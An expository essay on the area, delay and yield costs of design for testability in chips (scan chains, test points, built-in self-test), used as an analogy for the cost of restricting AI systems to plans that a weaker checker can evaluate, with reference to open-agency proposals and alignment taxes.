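# The Cost of Designing for Testability, and Whether Checkable AI Plans Could Compete

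## What testability means and what it can cost

Testability is how easily and reliably someone can find faults in an engineered system. Engineers in several fields accept a larger chip, a slower program or a later product to get it. Some researchers now propose that AI developers accept a similar trade-off and let AI systems act only on plans that a person or a weaker machine can check first. Nobody knows yet how large that trade-off would be, or whether competing firms would accept it. Such trade-offs have a longer record in chips, software and formal proof.

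Suppose a manufacturer makes two chips that do the same job, each with an internal 32-bit counter that adds one whenever a pulse arrives. On the first, the sealed chip, a tester can reach only the ordinary pins. To check the counter's top bit, the tester has to send more than two billion pulses and hope that some output pin shows whether the bit flipped, so a broken top bit can go unnoticed for a long time. The second, the open chip, has extra wiring and a test mode that lets the tester load any number into the counter, run the chip for one step and read the number back. This lets the tester find a broken top bit almost at once.

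*State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982), a survey for the US Air Force, describes a milder remedy for such a counter. Stepping a 32-bit counter once through every state takes about 4.29 billion pulses. If the designer splits it into four eight-bit stages, each with its own pulse input, the longest count sequence falls to 256.

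### Controllability and observability

Testing a system requires both controllability, the ability to set its internal state from outside, and observability, the ability to read that state from outside. Breuer and Carlan explain that to catch a fault at some point inside a circuit, the tester must drive that point to a value at which the fault causes an error, then carry that error to an output pin.

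Controllability and observability come from control theory, according to *Testability Measures*, course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Engineers turned them into numbers in the 1970s. SCOAP, a program Goldstein developed at Sandia Laboratories in 1979, scores each wire on how hard it is to force to 0, to force to 1, and to observe. Further scores cover circuits with memory. A NAND gate, which has no memory, outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. If its *n* inputs connect directly to pins, each input scores 1 to set. Forcing the output to 0 then scores *n* + 1, because the tester has to set every input, while forcing it to 1 scores 2, because one input is enough. To observe one input, the tester must hold all the others at 1, so that input's observability score is the output's observability score plus *n*.

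These scores are only proxies for testability. TMEAS, a rival program from Bell Laboratories, gives the same gate a controllability of 1/2^(*n*−1), which halves with every added input, whereas Goldstein's scores rise slowly or stay the same. Breuer and Carlan prefer Goldstein's version as closer to intuition, but they doubt that any simple formula captures testability. An engineer wants tests that are easy to generate, a short test sequence, cheap equipment, high fault coverage (the share of possible faults that the tests detect) and a good idea of where the fault lies. These goals conflict. Trying every possible input pattern, for example, takes almost no planning but can take a very long time.

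Design for testability, or DFT, means changing a design so that engineers can test it more cheaply or more thoroughly. Sometimes a designer modifies a finished circuit, adding an input to a part that is hard to control or an output to a part that is hard to observe. Spare pins are scarce, so designers can make only a few of these additions. In other cases, designers plan for testing from the start. The best-known method is the scan chain, which in test mode joins a chip's storage cells into one long register that a tester can fill and empty through one or two pins.

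### Plans that a checker can evaluate

A plan for building a factory, like a chip, can be hard to inspect. A plan is checkable if it is stated so that a checker less capable than the planner can tell whether it is acceptable before anyone carries it out. Under the proposal considered here, one system proposes plans, a checker evaluates them, and only plans that the checker can evaluate go ahead.

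Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described a loose form of the idea that he called the open agency model. In an open agency, generative models produce many candidate plans, separate critics compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget and a schedule. Most candidates are discarded anyway, so little is lost by being strict about clarity, and Drexler remarks that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." He contrasts this model with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may in effect be secret. In his later post *Role Architectures*, humans choose between plans, and AI systems help evaluate and explain them.

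Drexler expects that separating planning, action and auditing will have little downside where the separation matters most. He grants that a unitary agent may drive a car efficiently, since driving calls for fast decisions. But developing a drug requires coordinating many skills over time, and he thinks merging the three functions into one opaque process would only seem to make that work simpler. He bases this argument on how organisations already work and offers no measurements to support it.

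Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a much stricter form in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated by his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. In a comment on the scheme, he described accepting only one kind of argument from a superintelligent system, a demonstration that its proposed plan, combined with a model of the physical situation, satisfies a formal specification. All arguments about what is desirable happen earlier, while people draft the specification with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. Davidad's rule excludes the muddled plans that fail under Drexler's rule, and also clear plans whose merits nobody can state in the specification's language.

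In the theory of proof, a check is sound if it rejects every incorrect solution, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a weaker notion of completeness in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where they trained language models to write school-mathematics solutions that a smaller model could check. For each problem, a helpful solver must produce a correct solution that the verifier accepts, but the verifier may reject other correct solutions. This standard is more useful for plans, because rejecting a brilliant but obscure plan loses nothing if an equally good clear one is available.

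### Added cost and the cost of exclusion

Checking can have two kinds of cost. The first, an added cost, comes from attaching apparatus to a design that otherwise stays the same. In a scan chain, for example, designers put a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two signals, in front of each storage cell. The chip still does the same computation, but it is slightly larger and signals take slightly longer to pass through it. For an AI plan, the equivalent is the effort of writing out the reasons and the time the checker spends reading them.

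The cost of exclusion is the value lost when a rule forbids designs or plans that nobody can check, even good ones. UMBC's *Design for Testability and Scan*, also course notes, permits one type of storage cell in a scan design and bans two others, along with all asynchronous logic, which runs without a common clock. Breuer and Carlan also advise against asynchronous timing, because most automatic test generators cannot handle its variable delays. A designer whose best circuit is asynchronous has to give it up, even though nothing is wrong with it. The two costs usually occur together. *Scan design techniques*, a teaching page on the method, lists the costs of scan as enforced design rules, plus extra silicon area and delay.

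Engineers can often keep a design that a testability rule would exclude by adding something to it. Breuer and Carlan warn against redundant gates, because a fault in one may never show at the output. But some redundant gates are useful, for instance to suppress a stray signal that would accidentally reset a storage cell. In such cases, Breuer and Carlan advise keeping the redundancy and adding a way to switch it off during testing. Similarly, O'Reilly's *Scan design rules*, a textbook excerpt, distinguishes violations that designers must repair throughout a test from violations that matter only while data shifts along the scan chain. It is much less clear whether anyone can find similar additions that would make otherwise excluded AI plans checkable.

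A manufacturer can sometimes make up for the demands of testability by buying more silicon, and an AI developer by buying more computing time, but the added cost can still be too high. In 1972 Reddy published a circuit design in which a tester can find every fault of the standard kind, a wire stuck at 0 or 1, with at most 3*n* + 4 test patterns for *n* inputs. The design needs a finite amount of hardware, but according to Breuer and Carlan, it needs so many gates and layers of logic that it is impractical for most purposes.

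Let *P* be all the plans a planner could find, and *C* the plans in *P* that the checker can evaluate. The cost of exclusion is the value of the best plan in *P* minus the value of the best plan in *C*. Extra computing time lets the planner search *C* more thoroughly, and a better checker makes *C* larger. If *C* contains a plan as good as any in *P*, the cost of exclusion is zero and the planner only has to find that plan. If the best plans lie outside *C* for a reason that spending can't change, the gap remains.

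Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* provides a small piece of evidence that testability rules can exclude valuable designs. In the 1990s he let an evolutionary algorithm configure a real reprogrammable chip, scoring each candidate by its measured behaviour and setting aside the usual design rules. He described the resulting circuit as highly efficient. *Circuit Shorts* (2021), in the electronics magazine Elektor, adds that the circuit distinguished a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one with no clock and no external components, and that parts that looked unnecessary to people turned out to be essential. The scan rules would have excluded this circuit, but one tone detector is thin evidence about design in general, and a circuit whose essential parts look unnecessary is also a fair example of what testers fear.

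*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, as having an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. An AI planner with that sort of grasp might propose good plans for reasons its overseer cannot follow. A biologist can still check a predicted structure against a measured one without knowing how the model reached it. A plan is harder to check this way because the overseer has to judge it before the result exists.

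### Leike's three taxes

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) sorts these taxes by what the developer gives up. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already made a similar division into performance, cost and date. Chip designers consider similar tradeoffs in design for testability (DFT). Abraham's university lecture *Design for Testability* (2020) lists area, pins and performance as technical tradeoffs, and design time, yield and time to revenue as economic ones.

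| Leike's tax | What an AI developer pays | Nearest counterpart in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Lower capability, or extra computing on each query to restore it | Delay, and extra area on every copy |
| Development | Researchers' time, training compute, pay for human feedback | Design effort |
| Time to deployment | The wait between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one | Schedule, and so time to revenue |

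Chip area is the hardest cost to classify. The manufacturer pays for it on every chip, even though it looks like a design cost. Similarly, an AI developer pays on every query for extra inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer.

Leike proposes to measure the performance tax in inference compute. If an aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's score on some capability, the tax is *T*%. Always generating two answers and keeping the better one is therefore a tax of 100%. (He gives 40% for generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as his other example does, gives 30%.) Later work has named narrower taxes, including the legibility tax and the monitorability tax. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give easily checked solutions. The monitorability tax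 is the extra compute or small loss of capability that a developer accepts so that a model's written reasoning makes its behaviour easier to predict.

Leike's measure assumes that enough compute will complete the task. That is reasonable for an added cost, but an exclusion may make the task impossible with any amount of compute. In his example of a performance tax, OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, an image generator, with safety restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. If a filter blocks a harmless request, running the generator for longer does not produce the picture. The performance tax therefore covers both added costs and exclusions, and a figure for it means little unless one knows which it includes.

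### Gross and net cost

The costs so far are gross costs, meaning the overhead alone. The net cost subtracts what that overhead saves by making tests easier to devise and shorter to run, and above all by catching faults before they do damage. A set of course slides, also titled *Design for Testability*, lists area, pins, lost performance and design time as costs, but warns that skipping DFT means paying less now and more later. MCADCafe's *Scan Test*, a textbook chapter on custom chips, concedes a penalty in area and speed but judges that the benefits usually outweigh it.

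Design for testability (DFT) can increase the number of bad chips that reach customers, according to the slides. The extra test circuitry makes a chip larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a manufacturing flaw. DFT therefore has to raise fault coverage, the share of faults the tests catch, just to keep that number from rising.

The net cost can also be negative. Leike reports that alignment training has sometimes improved benchmark scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to untuned models of similar size. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, considers whether alignment might bring a net benefit in this way. The InstructGPT result is only loosely relevant to checkable plans, because customers were paying for a more helpful model, and the model wasn't restricted to answers that a weaker checker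 could evaluate.

Excluding plans has a net cost too, which is the value of the good plans lost minus the harm the rule prevented by stopping bad ones. This cost is the hardest to estimate because nobody carries out the forbidden plans to see how they would have gone. The costs and savings also don't always fall on the same people. The slides mention a standing conflict between design engineers, who give up area and speed, and test engineers, whose job gets easier.

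Four questions therefore apply to a chip, a program, a proof and an AI system's plan. What did its makers add or forbid? What did anyone measure? Who bore the burden, and who benefited? Did the practice last once competitors were free to do without it?

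## Scan chains in chips and their measured overhead

Digital chips contain two kinds of circuitry. Combinational logic is made of gates that have no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. Flip-flops each store one bit and take in a new bit at each tick of a clock. A sequential circuit contains both, and at every tick its logic uses the stored bits, called the state, and the signals on the input pins to compute the output signals and the next state.

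Even combinational logic is usually too large to test exhaustively. Ko (2004), in *Functional Scan Design at RTL*, gives the example of an adder for two 64-bit numbers, which has 2^129 input patterns. At a billion patterns a second, trying them all would take about 2 × 10^22 years. Test engineers look for particular faults instead, usually single wires stuck at 0 or 1. The adder has only 1,728 of these faults, so testing for all of them takes at most 1,728 patterns.

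A program called an automatic test pattern generator finds these patterns, a task that is much harder when the circuit has memory. If a fault shows up only when the flip-flops hold a certain state, the program has to find one sequence of inputs that brings the circuit into that state and another that carries the resulting error out to a pin. Lin, Marek-Sadowska and colleagues (1996), in *Test Point Insertion*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that one cannot directly control the present state or directly observe the next one.

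In *Design for Testability (DFT)*, lecture slides that accompany their work on chip testing, Agrawal and Bushnell (2001) show how much scan helps test generation for s5378, a standard benchmark circuit with 2,781 gates and 179 flip-flops. On a 200 MHz workstation, the pattern generator ran for 5,533 seconds and covered 70.0% of the circuit's 4,603 faults. After the designers added scan, it ran for five seconds and covered 99.1%, which was every fault any test could detect.

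### How scan works

In a scan chain, one extra pin switches the multiplexers in front of the flip-flops. In normal mode, each flip-flop takes its next bit from the logic. In scan mode, it takes the bit from the previous flip-flop in the chain, so all the bits shift by one place at each clock tick.

To test the top bit of the 32-bit counter from the previous section, the tester switches to scan mode and shifts in a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, which takes 32 ticks. The tester then switches to normal mode for one tick and sends a single pulse. A working counter now holds a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. The tester switches back to scan mode, shifts the contents out to a pin over another 32 ticks, and compares them with the right answer. The whole test takes about 65 ticks instead of billions.

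Scan turns a sequential test problem into a combinational one, because the pattern generator can treat every flip-flop as an extra input and an extra output. In s5378, this raises the number of inputs from 35 to 214 and the number of outputs from 49 to 228. The generator can then search for single patterns rather than sequences, and the chain delivers each pattern to the logic between the flip-flops and collects the result.

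Shifting patterns through the chain makes the test longer. Each result shifts out while the next pattern shifts in, so *n* patterns on a chain of *f* flip-flops take (*n* + 2)*f* + *n* + 4 ticks. That total includes a test of the chain itself, in which the tester shifts the sequence 00110011… through it to check that every flip-flop can change and hold its value. For s5378, 585 patterns take 105,662 ticks, whereas the original test's 414 patterns took 414 ticks. Agrawal and Bushnell's larger example, with 2,000 flip-flops and 500 patterns, takes about a million ticks. Designers shorten the test by splitting the flip-flops among several chains that shift at the same time.

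Scan has drawbacks besides the area it adds. Agrawal and Bushnell describe it as basically a slow-speed test and warn that random activity in the logic during shifting can draw too much power. A tester can also load a state that the chip would never reach in normal use. Obien notes in *Studies on F-Scan* that this leads to over-testing, where a chip may fail on a pattern that its users could never have produced.

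Engineers can use scan chains for more than finding manufacturing faults. *Trikarenos* (2023), a microcontroller for small satellites, has a separate scan chain for each processor core. Its designers can read out a core's complete state and load a faulty state in its place to see whether the chip's error-handling circuits recover.

### Estimating the extra area

Agrawal and Bushnell give a simple formula for the hardware that scan adds. They count a plain flip-flop as ten gates and a scan flip-flop as fourteen. For a chip with *g* combinational gates and *f* flip-flops, all of them converted, the overhead is

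4*f* / (*g* + 10*f*).

A design with 100,000 gates of logic and 2,000 flip-flops has 120,000 gates in total, and scan adds 8,000 more, or 6.7%. With the same logic and 20,000 flip-flops, the total is 300,000 gates and scan adds 80,000, or 26.7%. The overhead depends heavily on the flip-flops' share of the design, and it approaches 40% when they make up nearly all of it.

More recent cell sizes give a similar spread. *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation* (Paria, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025) lists the areas of cells in an open library for 130-nanometre chips. A plain flip-flop takes up 20.02 square micrometres and a scan flip-flop 26.28, so the scan version is 31% larger, not 40%. The paper also gives the total cell area of ten benchmark circuits with scan in place. Subtracting the extra 6.26 square micrometres for each flip-flop gives a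 scan overhead of about 6% to 19%. The overhead is lowest in a circuit with 34,458 gates and 3,030 flip-flops and highest in one with 2,315 gates and 625 flip-flops.

All of these are estimates that leave out wiring. A chain needs wires from each flip-flop to the next, and a control signal that reaches all of them. Agrawal and Bushnell's second formula includes that wiring:

overhead ≈ α*s* + (1 − β)/*T*.

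Here *s* is the share of cell area that flip-flops occupy, α is how much wider a scan flip-flop is than a plain one, β is the share of the chip's active area that wiring occupies, and *T* is the height of a cell, counted in wiring tracks. The first term covers the wider flip-flops, and the second allows one more track of wiring for each row of cells. Their example is a chip of only 2,000 gates, with *s* = 0.478, α = 0.25, β = 0.471 and *T* = 10. The flip-flops add 12.0% and the wiring 5.3%, for a total of 17.24% after rounding.

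They also report measurements for the same chip. Chaining the flip-flops block by block, following the structure of the design, increased the area by 16.93%, close to the calculated figure. Arranging the chain to suit the layout increased it by 11.90%, so nearly a third of the first increase came from the order in which the designers connected the flip-flops.

### Delay, and what the comparisons leave out

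Scan also slows a chip. According to Agrawal and Bushnell, the multiplexer adds about two gate delays to each path through the logic, and the extra wire on each flip-flop's output adds a load of about 5 to 6%. The slowest path, called the critical path, sets the clock rate, so the slowdown depends on that path's length. Two gate delays lengthen a forty-gate path by 5% and a ten-gate path by 20%.

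On the 2,000-gate chip, the measured clock rate fell to 87% of its original value with block-by-block chaining and to 91% with the better layout. Agrawal and Bushnell give typical scan overheads of about 10% in area and 5% in speed. Both overheads were higher in their own measured example, though a chip that small is weak evidence about large ones.

These comparisons set a design with scan against the same design without it, and both versions obey the scan rules. In Agrawal and Bushnell's procedure, the designer builds and verifies a circuit under those rules before adding the chain. If the designer gave up a faster asynchronous circuit to follow the rules, neither version contains it, so the percentages measure scan's added cost but not this cost of exclusion.

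Designers can adapt some of the excluded circuits to follow the scan rules, but this adds overhead. One rule requires every clock to come from an input pin, which bans circuits that use logic to switch a flip-flop's clock on and off. Agrawal and Bushnell's remedy is to connect the clock directly and move the switching logic to the flip-flop's data input. This keeps the function but adds a little logic to the data path.

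### Test points

Scan gives access to the flip-flops, but some wires deep in the logic between them remain hard to set or observe. Designers can add test points there. Vranken, Sapei and Wunderlich (2004), in *Impact of Test Point Insertion on Silicon Area and Timing during Layout*, measured how test points affect area and timing beyond the effect of scan itself. Their test point is a scan flip-flop with a second multiplexer at its output. In test mode, it records the incoming value and sends on a value the tester chooses. In normal use, the signal passes straight through both multiplexers, which delay it.

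They took two cores from Philips products and the benchmark circuit s38417, all in a 130-nanometre process. They laid out each circuit six times, once without test points and five times with test points numbering from 1% to 5% of the flip-flops. The results for the lowest and highest percentages were as follows:

| Circuit | Test points | Fewer test patterns | Extra chip area | Longer critical path |
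|---|---|---|---|---|
| s38417 (1,636 flip-flops) | 1% | 17% | 0.34% | 8.1% |
| | 5% | 22% | 1.77% | 10.4% |
| Wireless control core (3,653), 64 MHz part | 1% | 27% | 0.39% | 4.9% |
| | 5% | 46% | 2.30% | 35.8% |
| Signal-processing core (9,968) | 1% | 60% | 0.34% | 4.6% |
| | 5% | 79% | 1.70% | 13.3% |

Inserting 1% test points added little area, less than 0.5% in every case. The effect on speed was larger and erratic. In s38417, the critical path grew by 8.1% even though no test point lay on it, because the new cells changed where the software placed and wired everything else. With 2% test points, the signal-processing core was 1% faster than before because its wires were shorter.

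Whether a slower path matters depends on how fast the chip needs to run. The faster part of the control core needs to run at 64 MHz and reached 151 MHz even in its slowest layout, so it could lose a quarter of its top speed and still meet its target. The signal-processing core had a target of 40 MHz and reached 41 MHz without test points. Adding them slowed it by less than 5%, to 39 MHz, which was below its target.

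Vranken and colleagues took these delays from computer analysis of finished layouts, not from measurements of working chips. They also set the layout software to save area and ignore speed. They point out that stronger gates could recover much of the speed but would make the chip larger. One can therefore read their figure of "5% or more" as the speed loss before any attempt to reduce it.

Paria and colleagues tried to make test points smaller. In the cell library they used, a conventional point for controlling a wire takes up 36.28 square micrometres and one for observing a wire takes up 32.53. Their method reuses the chip's existing flip-flops and adds only a few gates around them, reducing the areas to 11.26 and 20.02. But they add these gates throughout the scan chain, whereas Vranken and colleagues chose a few places. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the four versions cut the number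 of test patterns by 24% to 32% but multiplied the area by 1.34 to 1.53 and the delay by 1.36 to 2.23.

Paria and colleagues consider these overheads acceptable and state that the added logic does not affect the critical path. That is hard to reconcile with their synthesis results, in which average delay more than doubles for two of the four versions. Choosing good locations for test points seems to matter more than making each one small, since 99 conventional test points removed 60% of the patterns on the signal-processing core.

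### Avoiding the critical path

Under partial scan, the designer converts only some of the flip-flops, often choosing them by looking for loops, in which a flip-flop's output passes through other flip-flops and returns to it. Loops let an unknown value circulate indefinitely. If the designer scans enough flip-flops to break every loop that runs through more than one flip-flop, the remaining circuit is much easier to test from its pins and its shortened scan chain.

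Lin and colleagues applied this method to eleven benchmark circuits with 32 to 1,728 flip-flops. It increased area by 0.6% to 9.0% and lengthened every circuit's critical path by 2.2% to 16.4%. The largest increase in path length was in a multiplier where the method scanned only two of 61 flip-flops. This added almost no area, but the critical path grew because a multiplexer was placed on it.

One way to reduce the added delay is to leave out of the scan chain any flip-flop whose path has no time to spare for a multiplexer. The program then has to break the loops elsewhere, so it usually scans more flip-flops. This eliminated the added delay in four of the eleven circuits, but in the multiplier the program scanned 22 flip-flops and the added delay stayed at 16.4%.

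Lin and colleagues' method sends the test data through logic that the circuit already contains. In test mode, a bit can travel unchanged along a path of ordinary gates from one flip-flop to another as long as the other inputs of those gates hold harmless values (1 for an AND gate, 0 for an OR gate). The designer adds a small gate upstream to force each of these values during testing. The designer can often choose where to put this gate, so it can go on a path with time to spare, and the critical path gets no new hardware.

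With this method, eight of the eleven circuits lost no speed, and the critical paths of the other three grew by 2.5% to 4.2%. The multiplier ran at full speed with 19 flip-flops scanned, but its area overhead rose from 0.6% to 9.5%. In another circuit, the area overhead rose from 9.0% to 27.4%. The method reduces delay by using more chip area, which is worthwhile if speed matters more than the cost of the chip.

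The same trick can also shrink full scan. Lin and colleagues estimated that it would cut scan's area overhead by 22.5% to 83.3%, assuming a multiplexer takes up twice the area of an added gate. In the best case, existing logic could supply 1,440 of the chain's 1,728 links. In 2004, Ko pursued a related idea by describing the chain at an earlier stage of design, so that synthesis software could share logic between the chip's normal work and its tests.

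These are computer estimates on synthesised benchmark circuits, and the search took more than four hours for one of them on a workstation of the period. But they show that much of the delay in a testable design can come from where the test hardware is placed, which a designer can change without making the circuit untestable.

### Built-in self-test

A chip with built-in self-test generates its own test patterns and checks the responses, so it relies less on an external tester. For ordinary logic, the patterns usually travel through the scan chains. In an example from Agrawal, Kime and Saluja, a chip with 200 flip-flops in one chain needs 201 clock periods for each pattern, 200 to shift it in and one to capture the response.

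A generator of random-looking patterns is small, but random patterns miss some faults. An AND gate with twenty inputs outputs a 1 for only about one random pattern in a million, so a fault that can be detected only when the output is 1 will probably be missed. Designers can add test points to make such faults easier to detect, but these bring the delays that Vranken and colleagues found. They can instead improve the generator and leave the circuit unchanged.

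In *Application of deterministic logic BIST on industrial circuits*, Kiefer, Vranken and colleagues describe self-test hardware that flips selected bits in random test patterns so that the patterns catch faults they would otherwise miss. On industrial circuits of up to 100,000 gates, the hardware achieved complete fault coverage with 10,000 patterns and typically took up 5% to 15% of the area. A designer who accepts lower coverage or a longer test can use less hardware.

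Memory needs less added circuitry for self-test, because it consists of identical cells and one small controller can step through all of them. *BIST for Embedded RAMs, ROMs and PLAs in Custom VLSI* reports that self-test for memories and other regular blocks increased chip size by 3% to 5%. Electronic Design's *Embedded IC Test* cites a supplier's estimate of about 1,000 gates for each self-test controller, beyond what scan already needs. Ten controllers would add 10,000 gates, or 1%, to a million-gate chip. The supplier was selling the controllers, so its figure is best treated as a lower bound.

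Large chips also carry hardware that compresses test data, which lets a few pins feed many short scan chains. *Area Overhead* (Devani, Chaniyara and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at a design-services firm, puts this hardware at about 1% of the area of a 40-nanometre design with 22,441 scan flip-flops. Test points and the wrapper logic that isolates a block during testing take up additional area.

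### Large processors and AI accelerators

AI accelerators use the same methods. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* (2026) quotes an engineer at the packaging firm Amkor as saying that the accelerators' logic blocks are scan-enabled. But published overhead percentages for a complete modern accelerator are scarce. The figures from 2020 onwards mostly cover part of a chip or measure testing time.

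An accelerator may contain many copies of the same core. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced DFT And Silicon Bring-Up For AI Chips*, an article about Siemens design tools, explains that putting complete test logic in every core duplicates the wrappers, compression logic and memory self-test controllers. Testing the whole chip as one block avoids the duplication, but the pattern generator then takes longer and needs far more computer memory, and the designers have to run scan chains through all the cores. The article recommends a compromise in which several cores share one set of test logic, but it gives no figure for the area.

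Identical cores need identical test patterns, so a tester can send the data once and let the chip distribute it and compare the responses. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Success Stories For Packetized Scan Data*, Intel reported in 2020 that sending scan data around a chip in packets cut both the volume of test data and the number of test cycles by 43% compared with its earlier method. This shortens testing, but the figures don't show how much silicon the packet network occupies.

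For AI hardware, the clearest overhead figures come from circuits that check for faults while the chip is in use. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes one for a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply and add numbers for a neural network. Each time the array loads a new block of the network's weights, the circuit runs four test inputs through it before the real data. This adds four clock cycles per block, which lengthened the running time of the tested networks by 0.5% to 2%. The extra hardware takes up 3% of the array's area, and a smaller share of the whole accelerator, since the array is only one part of it.

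*Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024) reports a smaller overhead for a design that combines a simple processor with units for AI arithmetic. Logic that detects and repairs bits flipped by radiation increased the design's area by an average of 0.6% in a 130-nanometre process. This logic handles errors during operation and does not replace scan, so its area would be in addition to any needed for factory testing.

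## Why chip makers came to accept the overhead

Manufacturers make hundreds of chips at a time on a wafer of silicon, and processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the chips on it contain. Making a chip larger to fit test circuitry therefore raises its cost, because fewer chips fit on the wafer and each one is more likely to have a defect. Chip makers had to weigh this added cost against what they would save on testing and on faulty chips, and for more than twenty years they reached different conclusions.

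### What extra area costs

The yield of a manufacturing process is the fraction of its chips that work. UMBC's *Test Economics*, a set of course notes, predicts it with the formula

*Y* = (1 + *Ad*/α)^(−α).

Here *A* is the chip's area, *d* is the average number of defects per unit of area, and α describes how strongly the defects cluster. A smaller α means stronger clustering. Clustering helps the manufacturer, because several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. In the notes' example of two wafers with 22 chips each, the wafer with scattered defects has 12 good chips and the one with clustered defects has 17.

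In UMBC's worked example, a chip measures 8 mm by 8 mm, or 0.64 square centimetres, with *d* = 1.25 and α = 0.5. That makes *Ad*/α equal to 1.6, and the yield is 2.6^(−0.5), or 0.62. If design for testability (DFT) enlarges the chip by 10%, the yield falls to 2.76^(−0.5), or 0.60. A wafer that costs $100 to process holds 400 of the original chips, of which about 248 work, so each good chip costs 40.3 cents. The same wafer holds only 364 of the larger chips, of which about 219 work, at 45.7 cents each. The silicon cost of a good chip has risen by about 13%, not 10%. (The notes give 15%, because they round both costs to whole cents before comparing them.)

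This penalty depends on the chip and the production line. On a very small chip or a very clean line, 10% more area raises the cost by little more than 10%. If the defects do not cluster at all, the formula becomes *Y* = e^(−*Ad*), and in UMBC's example the same increase in area raises the cost by 19%. UMBC considers this formula too pessimistic in general but possibly more accurate for a new design, so test circuitry may be most expensive when a product has just gone into production.

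### What missed faults cost

No practical test catches every bad chip. The defect level is the share of shipped chips that are bad, and Williams and Brown published a simple formula for it in 1981:

defect level = 1 − *Y*^(1−*T*),

where *T* is the fault coverage. Suppose that a chip has *n* possible faults and that each one occurs independently with the same small probability *p*. The chance that a chip has no faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the yield *Y*. A chip passes the test if it has none of the *Tn* faults that the test can detect, and the chance of that is *Y*^*T*. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of passing chips that are good, *Y*^(1−*T*), and the rest are bad.

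Electronic Design's *Using DFT in ASICs* (1995), an article by a Texas Instruments engineer, applies the formula to a process with a 70% yield. At 90% fault coverage, 3.5% of shipped chips are bad (35,000 per million). At 99% coverage, 0.36% are bad (about 3,600 per million). UMBC states that customers for commercial chips find more than 500 bad chips per million unacceptable. Meeting that limit at a 70% yield takes 99.86% coverage. In the benchmark circuit s5378 from the previous section, scan raised coverage from 70.0% to 99.1%. At a 70% yield, that increase would cut the share of shipped chips that are bad from about 10% to 0.3%.

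Real faults are not independent. One defect can cause several, which makes a bad chip easier to catch. UMBC adjusts the formula for this and fits it to data from an IBM chip with full scan, 116,000 gates and 5,280 scan cells. IBM tested 18,466 of these chips, and about 24% failed. With fault coverage of 99.79%, the fitted formula predicts 168 bad chips per million shipped, while the simpler one predicts about 570. Both numbers are estimates, not counts of chips customers returned. IBM ran these tests at 2.5 MHz on a chip that works at 40 to 50 MHz, so a chip whose only fault was being too slow could have passed.

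In UMBC's example, test circuitry makes the chip larger and lowers its yield, but only slightly increases the share of shipped chips that are defective. With coverage fixed at 90%, the defect level rises from 4.7% to 4.9%. Raising coverage to 90.6% would cancel the increase, and scan usually raises coverage much further.

A bad chip costs more the later someone finds it. Under the rule of ten that engineers use, as Electronic Design explains it, finding a bad chip after assembly onto a circuit board costs about ten times as much as finding it before, and finding it in a system at a customer's site costs about a thousand times as much.

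For a rough break-even calculation, suppose DFT adds 10% to the area of UMBC's chip and raises its fault coverage from 90% to 99%. By the simple formula, about 42,000 fewer bad chips reach customers for every million shipped, and the extra silicon costs about $54,000. DFT then pays for itself if keeping one bad chip from a customer is worth more than about $1.30. The $100 wafer price is a classroom figure, but even at $1,000 per wafer, the break-even point would be only about $13. The calculation leaves out any loss of speed and any savings on testing from DFT.

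### Models of the whole trade-off

The saving on testing can exceed the cost of the extra silicon. Illman (2002), in *DFT for SoC*, considers a product that sells a million chips at $20 each. Adding 5% to the chip's area costs $1 million in silicon. Testing every chip for ten seconds on the wafer and ten more in its package costs $2 million, at ten cents a second. A workstation costs about $20,000, and a three-year licence for a test generator about $100,000. Illman concludes that engineers should solve test problems with computing time wherever they can, rather than with extra area or tester time. He makes an exception for scan, because no known program can generate tests for unrestricted sequential logic, however long it runs. He worked for a subsidiary of Cadence, which sells design software, so his advice favoured his employer's products.

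Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a broader model. In *To DFT or not to DFT?*, Wei, Nag and colleagues (1997) ran it with a range of values typical of industry. The model gave a clear answer for some combinations of values but not for others. They attribute the uncertainty to a poor understanding of the link between DFT's costs and its benefits. In *Modeling the economics of testing*, Nag, Gattiker and colleagues (2002) varied production volume, yield, chip size and test properties, and identified conditions in which DFT pays and others in which a manufacturer should not use it. Their model also covers yield learning, in which a manufacturer finds out why chips fail and corrects the production process. They built it from simple cause-and-effect relationships in published research and do not consider it complete.

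A conference paper from 2000 shows where such boundaries can fall. Lu and Wu, in *Cost and Benefit Models for Logic and Memory BIST*, modelled the economics of built-in self-test for one logic chip and one memory. For logic, they calculate

net benefit = extra revenue from earlier sales + saved tester cost + saved labour − extra silicon.

The revenue and labour savings come once per design, however many chips the firm makes. The tester savings and silicon costs apply to every chip, and in this example the extra silicon costs more than the tester time it saves. If the one-off gain is *F* dollars and the net loss on each chip is *c* dollars, self-test pays until the firm has made *F*/*c* chips, which was about four million for Lu and Wu's logic chip.

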